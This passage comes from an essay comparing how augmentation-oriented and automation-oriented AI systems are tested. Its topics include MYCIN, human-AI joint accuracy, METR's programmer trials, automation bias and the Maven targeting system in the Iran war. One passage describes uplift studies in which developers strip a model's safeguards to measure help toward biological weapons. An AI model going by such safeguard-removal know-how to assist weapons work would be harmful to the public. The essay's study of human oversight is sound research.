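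English later moved to Xerox PARC, where he helped run a much better experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (Card, English and Burr, 1978). The students in it had never used any of the four devices, and each practised with a device for 1,200 to 1,800 trials, until they had nearly stopped improving. The targets came in four sizes and at five distances. The mouse took 1.66 seconds on average, with errors in 5 per cent of trials. The joystick took 1.83 seconds, with errors in 11 per cent, and both sets of keys were slower than the joystick.

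The results also fitted a formula. With D as the distance to the target and S as its size, the time to move the mouse and select the target was about:

1.03 + 0.096 × log₂(D/S + 0.5) seconds

This is a version of Fitts's law, which psychologists had developed for hand movements. Adding 0.36 seconds for reaching the mouse gives 1.87 seconds for a single character at a typical distance, close to the 1.93 seconds measured in the earlier experiment. Before building anything, a designer could now estimate how long a pointing task would take.

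Five people took part, and Card and colleagues excluded one student who was far slower than the rest. That is defensible when the aim is to model skilled performance, but a safety engineer would have wanted to know more about that student. People who struggle with a system are often the ones it endangers, so a test that removes them will make the system look safer than it is.

### What usability tests counted

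Researchers also tested the commands that people typed. In a 1980 experiment that Embley and Nagy describe, Ledgard and colleagues gave 24 paid subjects two versions of the same text editor, one with terse symbols and the other with English phrases. Subjects completed 63 per cent of the editing work with the English version and 48 per cent with the symbols. Of their commands, 7.8 per cent were faulty with the English version and 16 per cent with the symbols. Because both versions could do exactly the same things, examining the software alone would not have revealed these differences.

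Ledgard's team also counted harm in their scores, though the only thing at risk was a practice document. They measured completed work as the number of correct changes minus the number of wrong ones, and efficiency as the number of commands that improved the text minus the number that made it worse.

User tests could also reveal conflicts between goals. In 1974 Walther and O'Neil compared an editor that required full commands with one that allowed abbreviations and other shortcuts. People generally finished sooner with the flexible version but made more syntax errors, while novices worked faster without the shortcuts. Most people would accept the extra errors if the computer simply rejects a mistyped command, but the slower version may be better if a mistyped command can delete a file or change a drug dose. Choosing between the two from the experiment's results would require knowing how much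 harm each kind of error does.

Augmentation researchers disagreed about which users mattered. Engelbart thought that designers worried too much about making systems easy to learn. He compared his own system, NLS, to a car, which nobody expects to drive without learning the controls, the rules of the road and "safe-driving tactics". Drivers also have to pass a test before they may drive alone, but Engelbart proposed nothing like that for NLS. When Teresa Roberts taught four text editors to beginners in 1979, NLS did quite well, though only four beginners learned it. They needed 7.7 minutes to learn each editing task, compared with 6.2 for the easiest editor and 19.5 for the hardest.

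These experiments were exceptions at the time. In 1981 Embley and Nagy wrote that researchers had carried out very few controlled experiments on the command languages and structure of text editors. Testing became more common in HCI after the field's first conference in 1983, and small usability tests became routine. The usual measures changed less. ISO 9241-11, the international standard on usability, defines usability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A program can score well on all three and still injure someone who doesn't use it, such as a patient or a pedestrian.

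The newer research community that calls its subject augmented humans has not made safety a leading theme. Villa and El Ali (2026), in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, used software to sort more than 700 papers from the community's conferences by topic. The main topics were touch, wearable sensors, vision and eye tracking, interaction through the body, and sport and movement. Individual papers on exoskeletons or muscle stimulators may well report injuries or discomfort, but a count of topics would miss these reports. Villa and El Ali list safety among the issues the community needs to address as its devices move from the laboratory into everyday life.

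Augmentation researchers measured harm mostly as errors and wasted time for the person using the tool. That was reasonable for a text editor, but it left them with few methods for testing systems whose mistakes affect other people.

### MYCIN and tests without a user

AI researchers often tested their programs in contests. Grudin cites two famous successes, the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, in which a few driverless vehicles finally reached the finish line. Benchmarks are similar, with a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule. Neither contests nor benchmarks need a user. This makes sense for a chess computer, which has to win without help, but AI researchers tested advisory programs the same way.

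MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It came from AI research but was meant to advise doctors, who would still write the prescriptions. When its developers asked experts to judge its advice, the experts approved about 75 per cent of it. The developers then wondered whether any prescriber could do much better, since experts often disagreed. They also wanted to prevent the judges from treating a computer's advice differently from a person's.

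For the next study, a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten patients with meningitis. MYCIN and nine human prescribers each proposed a treatment for every patient. Eight outside specialists then rated the proposals without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979) that the specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable. For the five infectious disease experts on the Stanford faculty, the figure ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

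Eight judges rated MYCIN and each faculty expert on ten patients, giving 80 ratings each. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the best expert received 50. The gap is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the program clearly performed at a level similar to the experts'. The test was also more rigorous than the mouse experiment because it was blinded, and it dealt with decisions that could kill a patient.

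But no doctor used MYCIN in the study. The developers meant the program to advise doctors but tested it as if it would replace them. The results could not show whether a busy doctor would enter the right details, follow good advice or reject a dangerous recommendation. The obvious way to find out was to compare doctors who used MYCIN with similar doctors who did not. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so there was no evidence from everyday practice either.

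Developers can easily repeat a benchmark that tests a system without users after every change, and a run of thousands of cases can find rare failures that small user tests miss. Skipping such tests because the product has a human user would be careless, but it is also a mistake to treat the system's score as an estimate of how well people will do with it.

### Why the better machine can make the worse partner

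Let a be the share of cases in which the system gives the right answer. Let r be the chance that the person ends up right when the system is right, and w the chance that the person ends up right when the system is wrong. Then:

Joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

A benchmark measures only the system's own accuracy. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time but its explanations are poor. Its users are right in 80 per cent of the cases where it is right and 10 per cent of those where it is wrong, so their joint accuracy is 73 per cent. Another system is right only 80 per cent of the time, but people understand it better. Its users are right in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 50 per cent of those where it is wrong, so their joint accuracy is 86 per cent. A hospital that chose by benchmark score would buy the first system, even though its staff would make more correct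 decisions with the second.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, covered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. A seller could therefore truthfully say that AI had augmented the people in these experiments, even though using the better of the two alone would have worked better on average.

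The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent of the time. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who were better at the task than the AI also seem to have been better at deciding when to trust it. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision. They did better when the task was to create something, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

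Tong blames the losses partly on people trusting a machine too much or too little, and partly on people losing skills they no longer practise. He recommends systems that explain themselves, so that people learn what the machine can and cannot do. That may help in the long run, but the meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments with AI explanations and those without.

The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what AI can do. The experiments it covers were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and many used simple classifiers very different from current models. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of safety because it counts every error equally. A person who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they prevent the few errors that would kill someone.

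### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) shows how large the gap between solo and joint performance can be. In this trial, led by researchers at the University of Oxford, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of medical problems. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was often a search engine.

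When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models did no better than the people without them, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

Some of the loss happened because users left out important symptoms, and some happened later, when a model mentioned the right condition among several others and the user did not pick it out. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers tried replacing the human participants with simulated patients, a common way to save money, but these did better than real people and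 did not predict their results well.

The participants were healthy people reading about invented cases, and someone in pain might ask more questions or give up sooner. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Neither limitation justifies using exam scores as evidence that a model is safe for the public. A better model could close the gap, but confirming that would require a test with people.

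Developers of general-purpose AI sometimes run such tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors. Although OpenAI mainly aims to build autonomous AI, this study tested how well clinicians performed with the tool, an approach Engelbart would have recognised, and it measured errors that can harm patients.

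### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first, and he expected real gains to be obvious. METR tested programmers in early 2025 and found that they could badly misjudge their own gains.

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

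The result applied to experts working on code they already knew well, with tools that are long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the trial's difficulties in a February 2026 update. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

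METR thought the true gains were probably larger than it had measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR decided to redesign the experiment.

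As assistance becomes normal, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, and those who will may have lost some of their skill. Comparing people's work with and without a product is therefore easiest before the product spreads, when the results can also still influence the decision to release it.

### People in current safety tests

Most tests of AI safety still focus on the model. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed existing evaluations and found that the great majority tested a model's output, rather than what happens when people use the model or how it affects society. In *Beyond static AI evaluations* (2024), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argued that developers also needed experiments with users to detect harms that develop over a conversation, such as manipulation and excessive reliance.

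More recent safety reports do include people, but often only as a source of opinions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, includes a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to be wary of such estimates. Much of the rest of the card tests the model by itself, using automated questions, simulated conversations and tasks in isolated computer systems.

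The clearest exception is the uplift study, which developers use to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers give two groups the same task, one with ordinary resources such as the internet and the other with those resources and the model. Graders who do not know which group produced each answer score the work, and the difference between the groups' scores is the model's uplift. Developers often remove the model's safeguards for the test to learn what it could do if someone got around them.

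Anthropic used this design for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, giving participants up to two days to write a plan related to biological weapons. Because a written plan may not work in practice, the research group Active Site ran a laboratory version, which it reported in 2026. The group randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while carrying out biology tasks over eight weeks.

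The choice of baseline can change the result. A model will look more dangerous if the control group has only books than if it has a search engine or last year's model. If a developer always compares a new model with the previous one, each step may look small even when the total increase since the first model is large. The participants' skill also matters, because a model that adds little to an expert's ability may add a great deal to a beginner's.

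The companies that run uplift studies are trying to build autonomous AI, so their use of the method supports the view that hazard determines how developers test. It also shows that they know how to measure how well people perform with a model. They could use the same design to test whether ordinary users make worse medical or financial decisions with a model than without one.

### The comparison that would decide the question

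The evidence so far doesn't separate the effect of tradition from the effects of hazard, regulator and date. Text editors posed no risk to patients, for example, and researchers tested MYCIN before most doctors had used a computer. A fair comparison would use pairs of products matched for hazard, regulator and date. In each pair, one product would come from designers trained in HCI or human factors who set out to help a user, and the other from a team that set out to automate the task.

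Reviewers who did not know which product was which would then examine the pre-release test records. They would look for trials with the intended users, a comparison with the tools those users already had, a count of harms to other people, and any case where a bad result delayed or stopped a release. Companies would have to hand over unpublished tests, including those of abandoned products, because published results are likely to favour products that did well.

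If tradition made no difference, the assistive product would have the better record in about half of the pairs. With 20 pairs, it would lead in 15 or more by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the augmentation tradition had changed how people test.

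## Whether people with the final say catch the machine's mistakes

Much of the promised safety of an assistive product depends on the person who approves or rejects its suggestions, however well the maker tests it before release. That person makes the results more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, c the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Accuracy after review is:

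a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

This is the earlier formula for joint accuracy, with 1 − f in place of r and c in place of w. Review helps only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × f

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, and its reviewer catches half of its errors and overrides 4 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 25 of the 50 errors but spoils 38 of the 950 correct outputs. Accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.937, even though the reviewer sounds fairly competent. The effect of the same reviewer on other systems would be:

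| System's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 60% | 77.6% |
| 80% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 95.5% |

The break-even point is c / (c + f), or about 92.6 per cent here. A hospital that installs a better model and keeps its old review procedure could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. In practice the reviewer would probably change too, overriding the better model less often but also checking it less carefully.

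The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. With more options, a reviewer can notice an error and still choose another wrong answer. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In the example, review is still worthwhile if letting a wrong output through is more than about 1.5 times (38/25) as harmful as overriding a correct one. When the output is a proposal to bomb a building, the ratio is far higher, and a reviewer who rejects several valid targets to prevent one strike on a school is doing the job well.

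### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch a machine's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, describes the two forms of this bias that human factors researchers distinguish. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

Errors of commission are easier to measure. Researchers ask people for an answer, show them the machine's advice, and count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, favours this method because it separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their overall performance, but they abandoned correct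 estimates after seeing its wrong advice at a rate of 7 per cent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent in the West Point group and 3.9 per cent among the public. These rates may be lower than in ordinary work, where people often see the machine's answer before forming their own. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because every participant received a recommendation.

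Much of the older evidence comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem among professionals, although the pathologists show that expertise does not remove it.

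The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. An interface that lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection could therefore lower c without anyone intending it. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task.

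### Explanations, answering first and showing doubt

Explanations are the most popular remedy. They can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but they help when they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people followed fewer wrong answers. A doctor can verify an explanation that points to a visible spot on a scan much more easily than a list of the factors behind a risk score.

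Researchers can also make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Answering first also removes much of the time saving that organisations buy the system for, so managers have a reason to drop that step.

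Displays of uncertainty are meant to direct people's attention to the cases that need it. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and were more accurate. This approach depends on the system expressing uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, because people get no warning of errors it states confidently.

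In a stricter version, the system hides predictions that are likely to be unreliable and tells the user it has abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients in written cases. Without AI, they were right 66 per cent of the time. Wrong predictions reduced this to 56 per cent, and hiding those predictions brought it back to 64 per cent. But when the system abstained, clinicians missed 18 per cent more diagnoses and 35 per cent more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change, which matters a great deal if a missed illness is worse than an unnecessary test.

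### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer's skill can also change over months of working with the machine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that finding more adenomas reduces patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death.

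*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas less often when they worked without the software after it had become part of routine practice. In the three months before the centres introduced it, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

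The result fits Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade, but the study cannot establish that the software caused the decline. The researchers used existing records and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients who had unassisted procedures may have differed between the two periods, and the season or another change at the centres could have contributed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several measured differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. The review's search found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

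One small study had a result in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with the software to doctors trained conventionally. The software-trained group later performed better on measures of quality, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A tool might teach beginners what to look for while making experienced doctors less attentive. If so, a maker that measures c once, with new users, will not know its value a year later.

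### Palantir's claim to Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider used directing a battle as an example of people and computers making decisions together. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses, says it took its purpose from him. Shyam Sankar, now its chief technology officer, described the company's goal as "human-computer symbiosis" in MIT Technology Review's *Software That Augments Human Thinking* (2014), which traced the term to Licklider. Sankar said the founders learned this approach at PayPal, where an automatic system caught about 80 per cent of fraud. PayPal then built tools to help people investigate the rest.

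Others at the company had used the same language. Stephen Cohen, a co-founder, spoke of enabling "the ideal human computer symbiosis" in a 2013 Stanford talk, STVP's *The Relationship of Man and Machine*. Lonsdale, another co-founder, recalls in *Why We Built Palantir* that symbiosis was a leading theme when he recruited staff in 2003, and says technology should "augment, not replace" people.

These statements are better evidence than an ordinary marketing label that Palantir descends from the augmentation tradition, because Cohen and Sankar made theirs more than a decade before the war in Iran and the PayPal story describes a design choice. But they all come from people with an interest in the company, and none describes a test of whether analysts catch the software's mistakes. Palantir seems to have inherited the tradition's aim, but the statements don't show that it inherited a safety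 practice.

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, has more mixed origins. It began in 2017 as a project to automate an analyst's work of searching drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Palantir's later version, the Maven Smart System, combines radar, imagery, intercepted communications and other data. It helps identify targets and find the best-placed unit to attack them, and it suggests weapons. The Pentagon calls it decision support because officers approve the strikes.

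Human approval can be a small part of the process. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated up to the point where a person approves a target, after which the system passes the command to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. This arrangement is roughly level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

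### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model at the time.

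A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. One team would have far too little time to check each one, but 100 teams sharing the work would have almost two and a half hours per target. Analysts had also prepared many targets long before the war, and the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. With so many targets, even a low error rate would produce many victims. If 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong and reviewers caught half of those, 65 mistaken strikes would remain.

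Nobody outside the military knows the real rate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old and cover only recognising objects in images, which is one part of choosing a target.

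Evidence from an earlier campaign, in Somalia, is also limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose after early military AI was introduced there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. As with the Polish colonoscopies, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from everything else that changed. But the finding puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI made targeting more precise.

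### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

Most accounts agree that old information was a cause. The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as military. An analyst had noticed the changes years before the strike, but the note was in a tool not connected to the target database.

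People also had a chance to stop the strike. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither account identifies that platform as Maven. If the sources are right, officials made both kinds of mistake in the review formula by accepting a wrong target and overriding a correct warning.

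AI's role in the error is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted former officials and others who blamed the people who build target lists. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several contributing causes, including outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises that report, but its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the finding because AI was only one of the factors listed. It remains unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the approving officer saw, and how long anyone spent checking. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings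 by 26 November.

Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is consistent with an error in the military's own database, but it does not answer the charge of overreliance, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended. Sankar has also claimed much of the credit for the campaign. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he calls it the first large-scale combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. Since Palantir takes credit for the campaign's speed, it should be able to show that reviewers could keep up.

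### What a reviewer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and intentions that fit the role. Overseers also need enough time, as Bainbridge had pointed out earlier.

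To catch a system's mistakes, reviewers need some information that doesn't come from that system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, 2026) distinguishes overseers who form their own judgment from those whose judgment partly depends on the system's picture of the situation. If a database mislabels a target, an officer who checks the target against that same database will see the same wrong label. At Minab, the useful independent evidence was the analyst's note and recent satellite images. Connecting more sources, Maven's selling point, might have brought the note to someone's attention, but it could also make reviewers less likely to look anywhere else.

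Faas and colleagues studied tutors who oversaw an AI teaching assistant. Their October 2026 study adds most to the evidence on one condition, feedback. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If eight tutors each reviewed the required five conversations a week for twelve weeks, they would cover 480, less than a fifth. Halfway through the project, the researchers designed six changes to the interface. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing odd cases with one another. An inbox with comments on their feedback also helped, but they wanted comments more often.

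None of these changes could clarify for the tutors what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues point out that measuring how well overseers detect errors requires a fixed standard for what counts as an error, which the organisation has to choose. They measured how the work felt to the tutors and did not count missed errors, so their study cannot show whether the new interface made oversight more effective. The tutors also used the interface for only about three weeks.

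The military response to Minab shows how an organisation can withhold feedback from the people who need it. Cohen's sources said US Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved in the strike, although the information might have helped commanders who were still ordering attacks. They also said that by early July the military had not ordered a standard intelligence review. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A second AI system could catch outdated labels if it used recent images, but it would add little if it relied on the same database.

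### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can measure c and f directly by planting cases with known answers, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on the result. If reviewers catch about half the planted errors, roughly 100 errors are enough to estimate c to within 10 percentage points. Measuring f takes many more cases, because small differences matter. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half its errors, review lowers accuracy once f exceeds about 2.6 per cent. Estimating an f of 4 per cent to within one point takes about 1,500 correct outputs, though correct outputs are easy to find.

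The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes and be about as rare, since people who see an error every few minutes will stay more alert than usual. The organisation would need to repeat the test after several months, in case skills have faded, and whenever the underlying model changes. In October 2026, Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But a new model may make different mistakes, and officers who had learned to spot the old ones would have to learn to spot the new ones.

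Armed forces could test whether officers catch a machine's mistakes by adding schools and hospitals with outdated military labels to the target lists used in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. They could randomly vary the time allowed and whether officers see recent images from a separate source. To test whether the augmentation tradition makes a difference, researchers could give similar reviewers two equally accurate systems, one designed to support their judgment and the other to automate the task with an approval button added. If reviewers using the first system caught more errors without overriding more correct outputs, that would suggest the assistive design improves human review.

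## Medical software that advises and medical software that decides

American medicine comes close to allowing that comparison, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both programs that advise a doctor and programs that make a diagnosis without one. But since the 1980s the agency has required less of some advisory software, so if a maker of such software did little testing, the rules may be the reason.

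### The exemption for "competent human intervention"

In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy listing software that makers could sell without registering it or notifying the agency first. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, report that the list included products that "provide opportunity for competent human intervention". Makers had to notify the agency about products that excluded such intervention. A 1989 draft repeated the rule. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes a fuller wording, which covered systems "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". To qualify for the exemption, a maker had to let a competent person intervene, but did not have to show that the person would notice a mistake.

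The FDA worked from this draft for almost 20 years and, according to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), never released a finished framework for software. Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) reported officials' concern that better technology was undermining the exemption, and gave the example of a machine that administers drugs automatically.

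The exemption never covered all advisory software. In January 1996 the FDA held a public workshop on computer-aided diagnosis and published a summary (FDA 1996). Harvey Rudolph, an FDA official, placed these products at the high-risk end of medical software and said they needed review before sale. The public discussion included the view that systems only "aiding" a diagnosis should not have to meet the standard for a device that makes one. Mark Massi, who reviewed heart monitors for the FDA, said he would worry less about an algorithm if a suitable physician checked its output. He still routinely asked for performance figures, because many of the doctors using the machines were not specialists.

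Other speakers thought a person's involvement called for more testing. John Kennedy, a statistician, recommended evaluating the same patients with and without the device. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories feared that people reading cervical smears would become complacent and miss more. David Zahniser, whose company made smear-screening equipment, pointed out that taking part in a trial makes people more alert, so both groups in a comparison needed to know they were in a trial. The FDA heard these arguments for measuring the joint performance of person and device two years before it approved the first such product for mammography.

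In December 2016 Congress wrote an exemption for advisory software into law, in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which a program must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
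2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

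The first criterion applies regardless of who makes the decision, so a program that marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram remains a device even if a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A program that lists chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has already confirmed, roughly as Watson for Oncology did, can escape regulation if it meets the fourth criterion. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, so the exemption still depends on a competent human receiving the advice.

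The fourth criterion descends from the 1987 wording, and two law professors, Barbara Evans and Pilar Ossorio, identified a weakness in it early, in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (2018). The maker only has to intend the software to make the basis for its advice clear, whether or not it succeeds, and in practice the maker's own statements tend to determine what it intended. Evans and Ossorio also questioned whether a doctor's power to overrule software always makes patients safer, since a doctor may reject sound advice as well as bad.

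### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance on the four criteria was unpopular with software makers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) records the complaint that the guidance imposed limits with arguably no basis in the statute. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January.

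The main concession is for software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the view that a program offering one specific answer, instead of a list of options, was doing more than supporting a decision. It still holds that view, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such programs when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

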